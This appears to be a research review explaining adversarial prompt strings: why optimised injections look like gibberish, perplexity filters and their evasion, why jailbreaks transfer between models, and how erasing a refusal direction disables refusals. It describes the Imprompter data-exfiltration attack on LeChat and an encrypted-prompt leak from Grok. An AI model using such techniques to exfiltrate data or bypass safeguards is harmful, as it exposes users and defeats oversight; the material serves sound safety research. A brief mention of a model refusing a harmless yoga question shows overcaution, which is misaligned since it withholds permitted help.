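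Some models also resist attacks by asking for clarification. GPT-5 often asked for more details in response to TAP's attacks, even when the attack included an instruction not to ask questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that Chen and colleagues couldn't test it properly, because AgentDojo requires agents to act at once. A model that does this would score well against transferred strings whether or not it recognised them as attacks. It isn't clear whether developers trained these models to ask as a defence or to handle unclear requests in general.

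Some of the resistance may come from safeguards outside the model. Chen and colleagues reached Claude 3.5 Sonnet through a service that applied Amazon's filter, which they think probably lowered their success rate. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded about 31% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Hofer and colleagues don't report whether the closed models they tested were behind a filter, so their figures may reflect the providers' protections as well as the models. This hardly matters to an attacker, but it leaves open whether the strings would have affected the models themselves.

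Finally, the strings may have failed because they were weak. They were optimised on a single model with four billion weights, and most didn't work reliably even on that model. The competition's results suggest that attacks on weak models seldom work on strong ones. Zou and colleagues and Rajput and Subramanyam optimised strings on several models, and those strings worked on some closed models. However, they were jailbreaks, and some of the attacks used many tries per request. Hofer and colleagues list the single source model as a limitation and leave open whether the gap will last as open-weight models approach closed ones in capability.

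## Why the strings hide their purpose from readers

Unlike Hofer and colleagues' injections, the strings in Fu and colleagues' Imprompter study don't reveal their purpose in plain English, though most optimised strings look garbled rather than harmless.

### Unreadable is not the same as harmless-looking

"Innocuous" can cover at least four properties:

| Property | What happens when a person meets the input | Example |
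| --- | --- | --- |
| Unreadable | They can't tell what it asks for | The Imprompter strings |
| Harmless-looking | They take it for something safe | A photograph with slightly altered pixels |
| Fluent | They read it as ordinary language | An injection that a person or a language model wrote |
| Invisible | They never see it | Instructions hidden in a document |

An input can have one of these properties without the others. Hofer and colleagues' plain instruction was fluent but openly stated its purpose. The changes Fu and colleagues made to a picture of frosted doughnuts are hard to notice, so the picture looks harmless even though everyone can see it. Most optimised text has only the first property and looks like a corrupted file.

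An attacker who shares a string as a useful prompt has to rely on the accompanying description to reassure users. In Fu and colleagues' example, a job applicant called Alice wants help with a cover letter and finds the string on a prompt-sharing site. She pastes it into LeChat, expecting it to polish her letter. The reply looks empty, so she concludes that the prompt doesn't work. It looks empty because the image it loads is a single transparent pixel.

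It is unclear how many people would behave like Alice, because Fu and colleagues didn't test the strings on users. They argue that people increasingly share optimised prompts for legitimate purposes, as they share apps, and that malicious ones could spread in the same way. If so, users may come to see strange-looking prompts as normal.

Hiding a string's purpose matters much less when nobody reads the input. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) saw little value in making attacks invisible, because people don't check what goes into a language model. They were studying jailbreaks, where the attacker has nobody to hide from. The same is often true of a string in a web page that an agent fetches by itself. Hiding the purpose helps an attacker mainly when the user has to paste the string in, or when somebody later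 inspects the page or email it came from.

### Why a search produces gibberish

The loss in a search like GCG doesn't measure readability, so the search doesn't favour a clear sentence over a jumble of punctuation and word fragments with the same loss. There are vastly more jumbles than sentences, so the search will almost never end on readable text. Even if it passes through a readable string, the next swap will probably break the grammar.

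This is enough to explain why most optimised strings are gibberish, even when their makers didn't care how they looked. Fu and colleagues deliberately steered their search towards tokens that people would find hard to read.

Attackers can also make unreadable inputs by hand. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) described an attack that made xAI's assistant Grok leak users' chats and other personal information. Rony Utevsky of the security firm Adversa developed it, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026). The researchers had told xAI in June, and the attack still worked when Ars Technica published on 20 August. The result resembles Imprompter's, but the text was unreadable because someone had encrypted ordinary instructions, not because a search had found tokens with a strange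 effect on the model. Unreadable text in an attack is therefore not evidence that the attacker used gradients or an open-weight model.

### Measuring how strange a text is

Researchers usually measure how unnatural a text is by its perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)] )

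If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 0.2, the negative natural log of each probability is 1.61. The average is also 1.61, so the perplexity is e^1.61, or 5. This is equivalent to an even choice among five tokens at each step. If every token has a probability of 0.0002, the negative log is 8.52 and the perplexity is 5,000.

Perplexity also gives a rough idea of how rare readable strings are. A perplexity of 10 means about ten plausible choices for each token, so there are about 10²⁰ plausible texts of 20 tokens. A vocabulary of 200,000 allows about 10¹⁰⁶ strings of that length, so by this estimate only about one in 10⁸⁶ would read like ordinary prose.

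Fu and colleagues calculated perplexity with Llama 3.1 70B, which gives ordinary text a score below 10. Their optimised strings scored from about 1,900 to 57,000, and their plain-English instructions from 110 to 616. The plain instructions probably scored well above ordinary prose because they are short and contain web addresses and markup. The string that worked in all 25 LeChat conversations scored 7,489, compared with 110 for the plain instruction for the same task.

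If a string has a much higher perplexity than the plain instruction, the researchers treat this as proof that it is obfuscated. But perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model, which isn't quite the same as how hard it is for a person to understand. The string with the highest perplexity in the study still contains English words recognisable as a request for nouns from the conversation, and a few such words can reveal a lot even if the tokens around them are extremely improbable.

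Fu and colleagues concede that the LeChat string appears to reveal part of its purpose once a reader knows what it does, but they add that this interpretation is "only valid in retrospect". That is probably true for most users, but a suspicious reader could notice the attacker's web address. All of the study's published text strings contain it, since the model has to get the address from somewhere, and a prompt for polishing a cover letter has no obvious need for one.

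### Gibberish that works like a sentence

If a reader who knows where to look can make out an instruction in the string, the model may be responding to a badly garbled instruction. The tokens could also work for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Four studies, all using harmless text, are relevant to this question.

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, looked for gibberish that has the same effect on a model as a given sentence. They took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna-7B write 100 replies to each. They then used GCG to search for a different prompt, which they called an evil twin, that made those replies as probable as possible.

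To measure how similar two prompts are in effect, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For an original prompt p* and its twin p, it is

KL = average of [log P(reply | p*) − log P(reply | p)]

where the average is over replies that the model gives to p*. It is zero if both prompts make every reply equally likely. A divergence of 4.4 means that the original's replies are typically about 80 times less probable after the twin. That sounds like a large difference, but a reply has many tokens, and small differences at each step multiply.

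For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it to guess a prompt that could have produced them. These are three of their examples:

| Original prompt | GPT-4's guess | KL of the guess | KL of the evil twin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Describe the star formation process. | What leads to the creation of new stars? | 16.3 | 4.4 |
| Name two ways to aerate soil. | How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 19.4 | 3.7 |
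| Identify the associations to the following word: eternity. | Can you enumerate some significant associations or ideas related to 'eternity'? | 12.9 | 3.9 |

The twin came closer to the original than GPT-4's guess did on 92% of the prompts when the search started from that guess, but on only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. So the gibberish is not generally better than a readable guess, and much of its success seems to depend on a readable starting point. Some twins also keep important words from the original. The twin for the soil prompt still contains "aerate soil" and the Hungarian word for "two", while GPT-4's guess left out the number and added a mention of a garden.

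The twins also worked on other models. GPT-4 rated how well the replies answered the original prompt. Replies to 71 of the 100 twins got the top rating on Vicuna-7B itself, compared with 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. These rates are much higher than most jailbreak success rates on closed models, but the requests were harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse.

Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable. When they added a penalty for unnatural text to the loss, the twins became more fluent but matched the originals less well. When they instead removed nearly half the vocabulary, leaving only tokens found in a collection of English text, the twins matched about as well as before. The foreign scripts and odd symbols in optimised strings are therefore probably not essential to their effect. Fluency is harder to get because it restricts how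 tokens can be combined, which leaves the search far fewer options.

### Keywords, fillers and the last token

The twins keep some relevant words, but even the tokens that look like noise seem to affect the model's behaviour. Melamed and colleagues tested this by replacing tokens one at a time with a marker for an unknown token. To their surprise, this generally changed the model's behaviour more for the twins than for the original sentences.

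Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, reached a different conclusion using a wider range of edits. They studied six open models, mainly Pythia-6.9B, for which they found 208 ten-token strings that each produced exactly the same continuation as a passage from Wikipedia. They then deleted and replaced tokens to see what each token contributed.

The researchers could shorten 73% of the strings without changing the continuation, and about a fifth of all tokens were unnecessary. Nearly half of the unnecessary tokens were digits, punctuation, fragments of code or unusual characters, compared with a quarter of the necessary ones. The researchers think many of the unnecessary tokens are there only because the search had to fill a fixed number of positions.

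Next, they tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Some tokens, which the researchers call "fillers", had hundreds of unrelated substitutes, since some token has to be there but it hardly matters which. Others, which they call "keywords", had only a few, usually related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran". They could almost never remove or replace the last token, which usually led naturally into the continuation even when the tokens before it made no sense together.

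Some token replacements changed the model's output in a sensible way. In one string, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". This would be very unlikely if the string worked as a single arbitrary code. Shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the effect, so it depends on their order as well as on which tokens are present.

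The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Melamed and colleagues used one fixed and rather unusual replacement, and measured any change in the probabilities of the replies. Rakotonirina and colleagues looked for any replacement that left the most probable continuation the same. A token can easily affect the probabilities without changing which continuation is most probable.

Rakotonirina and colleagues also tested how well people can interpret the strings. The four researchers looked at each string with its continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. Their judgements therefore had some basis, but the researchers were experts who already knew the output, so the result supports only the claim that the strings become partly legible afterwards.

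Ordinary sentences behaved similarly. The researchers could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the hardest to remove. If a model can complete a sentence from a fraction of its words, it can probably also complete a string that contains little more than such a fraction.

### How much meaning survives

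Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, tested whether models can use information written in gibberish. They searched for garbled versions of short texts that two open models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, could translate back into the originals. They then gave the garbled texts to five other models and asked questions about them in plain English. Some texts described things that don't exist, so the models couldn't answer from memory. Others were simple maths problems.

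As a control, the researchers shuffled the words of each original and inserted special characters, without any search. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Version of the text | Made-up facts: five models | Made-up facts: GPT-4o | Maths: five models | Maths: GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 98% | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Shuffled, no search | 54% | 61% | 27% | 25% |
| Optimised gibberish | 80% | 88% | 54% | 53% |

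The control shows how well a model can do using only keywords. For example, a model can answer a question about how much a company's share price rose just by finding "20%" in the garbled text. The maths problems are a better test because the model has to work out how the numbers relate to each other. On those problems, the optimised versions scored twice as high as the shuffled ones, so the search preserved something beyond the keywords, but the optimised versions still lost a lot compared with the original.

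Models without alignment training could also use the garbled text. Given eight worked examples in ordinary English, the pre-trained versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B solved 38% and 42% of the garbled maths problems, compared with 71% and 87% of the originals. The ability therefore seems to come at least partly from pre-training.

The researchers also fine-tuned three models on about 1,000 garbled instructions paired with answers in normal English. About half the time, a judge preferred these models' answers to those of models trained on readable instructions. On a separate set of tests, the largest model scored 75% after training on garbled instructions, 76% after readable ones, and 63% when random tokens replaced the instructions. The garbled instructions must therefore have contained something useful that random tokens did not.

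The results don't show that models have a language of their own, though the paper's title may suggest it. The strings contain many words from the originals, and when Duan and colleagues kept those words out of the search, the results were much worse. It is also not surprising that the strings had a recoverable meaning, because they were selected for being easy to translate back, which an attacker's search doesn't do.

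Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, compared evil twins with ordinary prompts on 17 open models with up to three billion weights. They also trained a small model on children's stories with a whole-word vocabulary, so that its twins wouldn't contain meaningless fragments. In both kinds of prompt, one token usually had far more influence than the others. This token was often a punctuation mark, though nouns were generally the most common kind of influential token.

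The twins also differed clearly from ordinary prompts. On the two models whose training text the researchers could check, the twins used rarer tokens. The researchers suggest that rare tokens may have a stronger effect in the search because a model has had less training on them. Simple classifiers could also distinguish twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, using a few of the model's internal activations. A model can therefore give similar replies to a sentence and its twin while processing them differently, and developers might use this difference to detect optimised strings.

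These studies suggest that much optimised gibberish is a damaged version of a meaningful text, with filler and a few oddities that helped the attack work. This fits the Imprompter strings well, since they contain recognisable parts of an instruction, but it fits jailbreak strings like Zou and colleagues' less well. In those attacks, the harmful request is already in plain English, and the gibberish after it only has to stop the model from refusing. None of the four studies analysed such strings, so jailbreak strings might have no comparable meaning to recover.

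### Filters that look for gibberish

If optimised strings have a very high perplexity, a developer could measure the perplexity of every input and block those above a threshold. Jain and colleagues tested this on five open models in 2023, soon after GCG appeared. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity among a set of plain harmful requests, so the filter blocked text only for being strange, not for being harmful.

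They also tested a version that checks the text in short sections. Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with a probability of 0.2 each, followed by a 20-token string with a probability of 0.0002 per token. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 20, because the ordinary tokens bring down the average. A filter that checks the last ten tokens on their own would measure a perplexity of 5,000.

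At most 1% of attacks using standard GCG strings passed the simple filter on any model, and none passed the sectioned one. But the simple filter also flagged about 6% of harmless prompts on average, and the sectioned one about 9%. These rates varied a lot by model, and the sectioned filter flagged 16% on Guanaco.

These error rates are a serious problem when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained an adversarial string, a filter that caught every string and flagged 6% of harmless prompts would raise about 600 false alarms for each real attack. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting one in ten harmless requests untenable. They suggest using the filter to decide which prompts need further checks, or to help identify malicious users.

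An attacker who knows about the filter could search for strings with both low perplexity and low loss. Jain and colleagues tried this and found that GCG couldn't achieve both. With a moderate perplexity penalty, the strings almost always passed the simple filter, but only about 20% passed the sectioned one, and they worked about as often as a plain harmful request with no string. With a larger penalty, they did even worse. Melamed and colleagues had a similar result when they tried to make their evil twins fluent.

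The researchers attribute this result to the weakness of the search methods available in 2023, so it is weak evidence of what a better method could do. Later methods do produce fluent attacks. Melamed, McCabe and Huang name two, FLRT and AutoDAN, but didn't include them in their analysis. People can also write attacks in ordinary prose, and so can language models, as GPT-5 did in Hofer and colleagues' tests. Fu and colleagues add that a text can have low perplexity and still be hard for people to understand, so a string might pass the filter without revealing its purpose.

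A gibberish filter also does not stop attacks that state their purpose openly. The plain-English instruction that sometimes worked on LeChat had higher perplexity than ordinary prose, but a filter strict enough to stop it would probably block many legitimate instructions that contain web addresses or markup.

Harmless inputs can score high for other reasons. Fu and colleagues point out that prompts people optimise for legitimate tasks are often gibberish too. The problem is probably worse for agents than for chat products, because agents read web pages, logs and code, which are full of product numbers, encoded data and other text that a language model can't easily predict.

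## Why different models respond to the same string

Nobody trains a model to react to a particular piece of gibberish, so it is odd that two models with different weights ever react to one in the same way. The most developed explanation concerns the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes from a text on the way to its next-token probabilities. The argument has three steps:

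1. Models trained on similar data come to represent inputs similarly.
2. An adversarial string works by exploiting the way a model represents its input.
3. A string that works on one model should therefore also work on other models with similar representations.

There is reasonable evidence that similar models tend to share weaknesses. It is less clear that their similarity is the cause, and little of the evidence comes from optimised strings.

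### The same puzzle in image classifiers

By 2014, researchers knew that a slightly altered picture that fools one image classifier sometimes fools others. They later found the same effect with other kinds of data, though it was often weaker in audio. Zou and colleagues and Ball and colleagues summarise several theories of why attacks transfer between models. In 2017, Tramèr and colleagues worked out conditions on the training data under which an attack would transfer between simple models, whichever ones the attacker used. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues pointed to the complexity of the models and the similarity of their gradients as factors.

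Ilyas and colleagues proposed the theory closest to the argument above, also in 2019. They claimed that classifiers rely partly on "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the right label but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. Suppose a faint texture appeared in most photographs of cats and few photographs of dogs. A classifier that used the texture would be more accurate, so most well-trained classifiers would probably learn it, whatever their design. An attacker who added the texture to a picture of a dog could then fool many of them, while a person would still see a dog. If the theory is right, attacks transfer because the models have all learned the same non-robust features from their data.

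The equivalent for text is less clear. A string of gibberish resembles very little in a model's training data, so it isn't obvious which predictive pattern it could contain. One candidate is the fragments of meaning that survive in many strings. Zou and colleagues noticed that strings optimised on several requests and several models together were more likely to have some recognisable structure. We would expect this if meaning is the part that models share, but it is only an informal observation.

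### Measuring how similarly two models represent text

To test the argument, researchers need to compare the models' representations. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compares which texts each model places close together. The numbers can't be compared directly, because two models may use lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one list has no particular connection to the tenth in the other. The paper takes its method from earlier work on the "platonic representation hypothesis", the idea that different models converge on similar representations because they all model the same world.

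The method looks up each prompt's nearest neighbours, the other prompts whose representations are closest to its own. Here is an invented example with four prompts and one neighbour each:

| Prompt | Nearest neighbour in model 1 | Nearest neighbour in model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How do I boil an egg? | Poach an egg | Poach an egg |
| How do I poach an egg? | Boil an egg | Boil an egg |
| How do I paint a fence? | Paint an egg | Paint an egg |
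| How do I paint an egg? | Paint a fence | Boil an egg |

Each row gives one link per model, from a prompt to its neighbour. The similarity score is the number of links found in both models divided by the number found in at least one. Three links appear in both models. One link is unique to each model, because model 1 groups painting an egg with other painting and model 2 groups it with other eggs. The score is 3/5, or 0.6, on a scale from 0 for no shared links to 1 for identical links.

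Angell and colleagues used 10,000 harmless prompts and the 100 nearest neighbours of each. Two unrelated sets of neighbours would share about one prompt and score about 0.005. A score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of each prompt's 100 neighbours on average. The researchers rarely saw higher scores, so even quite similar models differ a lot by this measure.

The test used only harmless prompts so that the score wouldn't depend on how the models handle refusals. This makes the test harder to pass, because two models that agree on harmless prompts may not agree on an attack.

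### Twenty models and 10,329 jailbreaks

Angell and colleagues tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion weights. They took an existing collection of 313 harmful requests, each rewritten with 33 jailbreak strategies, which gives 10,329 inputs. Every model answered every input ten times, for more than two million replies. An automatic judge scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it was.

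The researchers defined an input's strength on the source model as its average score over the ten replies. They counted the input as a success on the target model if at least one of the ten replies scored 0.5 or more. They then tested how well strength on the source predicted success on the target for each pair of models.

Their measure of this, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen input that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen input that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every success was stronger on the source than every failure. AUROC does not measure how often inputs succeed. If only one of the 10,329 inputs worked on the target, and it was also the strongest on the source, the AUROC would be 1. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the jailbreaks' success rate as fairly low.

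No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for one model to be a good guide to the other's weaknesses, but it isn't necessary.

The relationship was closer to a straight line among models with at least 14 billion weights. The researchers take this as a sign that the effect gets more regular as models grow, but only six of the 20 models are that large. Those six form 15 pairs, three of which match one 70-billion-weight Llama model with another. The researchers also chose the layer they took representations from partly because it best predicted transfer, so the relationship may look somewhat stronger than it would with a layer chosen in advance.

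The study's largest limitation for this report is that few of its jailbreaks used optimised strings. Most of the 33 strategies were techniques such as readable role-plays, appeals to authority and encodings. Two added GCG strings to the request, accounting for 626 of the 10,329 inputs, or about 6%. The researchers had not optimised these strings on the source model in each pair. The study measures whether the same inputs work on both models, which is related to transfer but not quite the same.

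Those 626 inputs probably had little influence on the overall result, since Angell says that GCG strings no longer work well on most models and that role-plays and similar attacks did best. The version published the following year, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026), reports that role-plays transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the request by altering its letters. The researchers suggest that attacks in natural language exploit what models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. Optimised strings could plausibly work in either way. In the talk, Angell said that different kinds of jailbreak may work through different mechanisms.

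### Vicuna's training and what imitation changes

When Zou and colleagues published the first GCG results, they suspected that Vicuna's training on ChatGPT's answers had helped their strings work on OpenAI's models. Researchers already knew that attacks on image classifiers transfer better between a model and its copy than between independent models. If the suspicion was right, the strings may have succeeded less often on Claude 2 because no source model had been trained on its answers, rather than because it was more robust.

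Their own results give the conjecture only modest support. Vicuna's training data came from GPT-3.5, but the better Vicuna string worked as often on GPT-4 as on GPT-3.5 and, by a more generous count, almost as often on Google's PaLM-2. In another test, strings optimised on Llama models that had been fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success rate across a set of closed models. That average can't show whether the conjecture holds, because the conjecture predicts an advantage on Claude in particular.

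Zou and colleagues proposed a better test: make similar copies of other models and see whether transfer to the originals improves. Angell and colleagues did something close to this with open models. They trained one model (the student) to imitate another model's answers to harmless questions, without using its answers to harmful ones. They did this for three pairs of models, with the two models in each pair coming from different families.

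Imitation made the models more similar in all three pairs. The largest increase in similarity score was from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models went from sharing about 44 of each prompt's 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two scores rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Transfer from the student to the imitated model also rose in every pair. In a separate test that used only optimised strings, those from the imitating student transferred better than those from the original student at every minimum strength on the student that the researchers set. Angell describes the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair and around 50% or more for the larger ones.

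This is the best available evidence that similarity affects transfer, because the researchers changed the similarity instead of just observing it. But the result for the fixed collection of jailbreaks doesn't mean that any of them became more effective against the imitated model, since neither the jailbreaks nor that model changed. Only the student changed, and with it the set of jailbreaks that counted as strong on the student.

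Suppose that 100 inputs work on the student and 20 of them also work on the other model, a transfer rate of 20%. If imitation then makes the student resist 50 inputs that the other model already resisted, the rate becomes 20 out of 50, or 40%. Success on the student now better predicts success on the other model, but the attacks are no more dangerous, because the same 20 inputs work on the other model as before.

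Something like this probably happened in at least one pair. Angell reports that a well-known role-play jailbreak was very effective on Qwen2.5-7B, with an average strength of almost 0.9, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly resisted it. After Qwen had imitated Llama's answers to harmless questions, it mostly resisted the jailbreak too. This fits the shared-representation argument, which implies a model could pick up another's resistance as well as its weaknesses. However, this evidence comes from a single jailbreak, the one with the biggest gap between models.

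The test with optimised strings is more informative because the strings were new and could actually have become more effective. But it counts only strings above a certain strength on the student, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean that more strings succeeded.

Two other problems make it uncertain that similarity was responsible. During imitation, similarity rose quickly and then levelled off, but transfer rates did not follow the same curve. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model. They also did not test a student that had imitated an unrelated third model, so it is hard to rule out that extra training of any kind would have had part of the same effect. When an audience member asked whether the new resistance came from the imitated model or from the training process, Angell replied that there might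 not be enough evidence to tell.

The paper's wording has become slightly more cautious. The 2025 version says that the increased similarity "causally improves" transfer, while the abstract of the 2026 version says that imitation "systematically increases" it.

### Models that behave alike but work differently

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a partly different explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that a text attack can transfer between two models whose internal numbers don't match at all, if the models respond to text in the same way. They argue that the internal numbers need to match only for attacks that change those numbers directly.

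They prove this for a simple network that represents an input as a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds the results. If network 1 represents an input as (3, 1) and has weights (2, 0), its output is 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 6. Network 2 stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 3), and has weights (0, 2), so its output is also 6. The two networks give the same output for every input.

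Suppose an attacker finds a text that network 1 represents as (−1, 1), which lowers its output to −2. Network 2 represents the same text as (1, −1) and also outputs −2, so the attack transfers. If the attacker instead adds (−4, 0) directly to each network's representation of the original input, network 1 outputs −2, but network 2, now at (−3, 3), still outputs 6 because its output does not depend on the first number.

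Real representations are much longer. If one network's representation is a random rotation of the other's, with 4,096 numbers in each, the best internal attack on the first network has on average about 1.2% as much effect on the second, and half the time that effect is in the wrong direction. Gupta and colleagues caution that real models may differ by more than a rotation.

Their experiments mostly fit the theory. The researchers trained ten image classifiers that were identical except for their random starting points. Changes to the picture worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the ones they were optimised for, but changes to the internal layers worked much less well. With language models, the researchers optimised lists of numbers to feed in directly in place of tokens. These rarely had any effect on independently developed models, but often worked fully on other versions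 of the same Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned on different data. The internal representations of those versions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means they point in the same direction), compared with less than 0.05 for independent models.

This may also explain why images optimised to jailbreak one model have rarely worked on others, even though images are much easier to optimise than text. Many models that accept images use a separately trained component to convert the picture into internal numbers, and each model's component does this differently. An altered picture therefore resembles an attack on a model's internals more than an altered text does. A later version of the study, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, contrasts this with text, which it describes as entering through a shared tokenizer. That isn't quite accurate, because models share the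 text itself but not always the tokenizer. Zou and colleagues' strings worked on some models that split the text into completely different tokens.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. Swapping or rotating the numbers in a representation doesn't change which prompts are close together, so the nearest-neighbour method would give networks 1 and 2 a perfect similarity score. Both groups of researchers could accept that a string transfers when two models organise text in the same way, even if the models store it differently.

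Neither explanation guarantees that a text string will transfer. Gupta and colleagues also optimised GCG strings on two models at a time from a set of 16 that accept images, then tried them on the other 14 without an image. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% on some models to 100% on others. Strings seemed to do better on models built on the same language model as the source, while the image component made little or no difference.

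Two models that answer ordinary questions similarly could still respond quite differently to gibberish, because little in their training makes their responses to it similar. The theory covers models that respond identically to every input, which no two independently trained models do.

### Cause or by-product

Models from the same family are more similar than models from different families. Angell suggests that this is because developers may train them on the same data or train one on another's outputs. Shared training could also give models the same weaknesses in another way, such as through the same examples of when to refuse, in which case similarity would predict transfer without causing it. Angell acknowledges that similarity may be "a proxy measure for what's actually going on here".

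The imitation experiment reduces this concern because its pairs came from different families, but imitation changes more than the representations. A student model trained to copy another model's answers probably also learns that model's phrasing and usual ways of starting a reply. This could matter a lot for optimised strings, since a search like GCG usually targets a particular opening.

Representations of ordinary text may also not determine how a model responds to an attack. An audience member at the talk pointed out that a Llama model would represent most prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would refuse very different things. Angell agreed that one could construct such a case. Meade and colleagues' Llama-2 experiment comes close to this case, because GCG broke an imitation of the chat model far more easily than the chat model itself. The two models started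 from the same weights, though nobody compared their representations.

Ball and colleagues tested a related prediction within single models. If a string exploits how a model represents a request, it should work best on other requests that the model represents similarly. They checked 990,000 combinations of string and request on each of four models. Strings did transfer better between similar requests, but similarity explained at most about 5% of the variation in success. So the strings don't seem to depend much on the subject of the request. They could still exploit something more general, such as how a model represents harmfulness.

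Similarity alone can't explain why strings transferred better from Llama 3.2 to Qwen than from Qwen to Llama 3.2 in Ball and colleagues' tests. The similarity score between two models is the same in both directions, and Angell and colleagues averaged transfer over the two directions to match it.

Low similarity between models might explain why strings optimised on Qwen3-4B hardly ever worked on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, since models from different families are less similar. But low similarity doesn't always prevent transfer, which was strong between some dissimilar pairs in the 20-model study. Outsiders also can't use this method to measure how similar a closed model is to an open one, because they would need the closed model's internal representations.

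If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, the representations of large models from different developers should become more alike over time. Gupta and colleagues point out that attacks might then transfer more easily, perhaps even attacks on a model's internal numbers. So far, though, newer closed models have mostly been harder to attack with prompt injection. Their developers have also been training them to resist such attacks, which could hide the effect of any convergence.

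## Why alignment training does not stop these strings

Alignment training makes a model likely to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak string has to overcome that tendency. A string that makes an agent load an image usually doesn't have to, because loading an image breaks no content rule and the agent would do it for any user who asked. To resist this string, the model would need a reliable way to tell the user's instructions from other people's text, which refusal training doesn't provide.

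Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap somewhat. A model might refuse to send a passport number to a stranger because doing so looks harmful, no matter who asked. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both as conflicts over authority, in which a jailbreak is a user's message overriding the system's instruction to be safe and a prompt injection is a tool's output overriding the user. But a model with refusal training can refuse even when nothing in its input tells it to be safe, so the two attacks need partly separate explanations.

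### Refusal as a direction inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called activations, which every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations that follow harmful and harmless requests. They averaged each group and subtracted:

v = (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n − (g₁ + … + gₘ)/m

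Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations for n harmful requests, and g₁ to gₘ are those for m harmless ones, all from the same layer and position just after the request. v is called the refusal direction. The researchers calculated it for many layers and positions and kept the version that affected refusals most.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose harmful requests A and B have activations (6, 1) and (4, 3), which average (5, 2), and two harmless requests average (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the refusal direction, (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). To measure how strongly an input activates refusal, researchers multiply its activations by the matching numbers in the refusal direction and add the results. For request A, this gives 6 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 24.

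Now suppose that adding a certain string lowers the first number by 3 and raises the second by 4:

| Request | Activations | Refusal activation | Activations with the string | Refusal activation with the string |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request A | (6, 1) | 24 | (3, 5) | 12 |
| Harmful request B | (4, 3) | 16 | (1, 7) | 4 |
| Average harmless request | (1, 2) | 4 | | |

The string lowers the refusal activation of both requests by 12. Request B started lower, so it ends up level with a harmless request, while request A stays well above that level. The string also changes the second number by 4, but this change is at right angles to the refusal direction, so it doesn't affect refusal activation.

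A difference between two averages could be a by-product of refusal rather than a cause, so Arditi and colleagues changed the activations directly in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. After they erased the refusal direction, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer, and adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. This is good evidence that the direction helps to cause refusals in these models.

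Newer work suggests that treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were more like one another than like those for refusing requests that were unclear or beyond the model's abilities. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that erasing one direction was enough to suppress refusal in small Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion weights or more. Size alone probably doesn't explain this, because one direction had been enough in some much larger models from 2023 and 2024. Changes in training, such as teaching models to reason before answering, may matter more.

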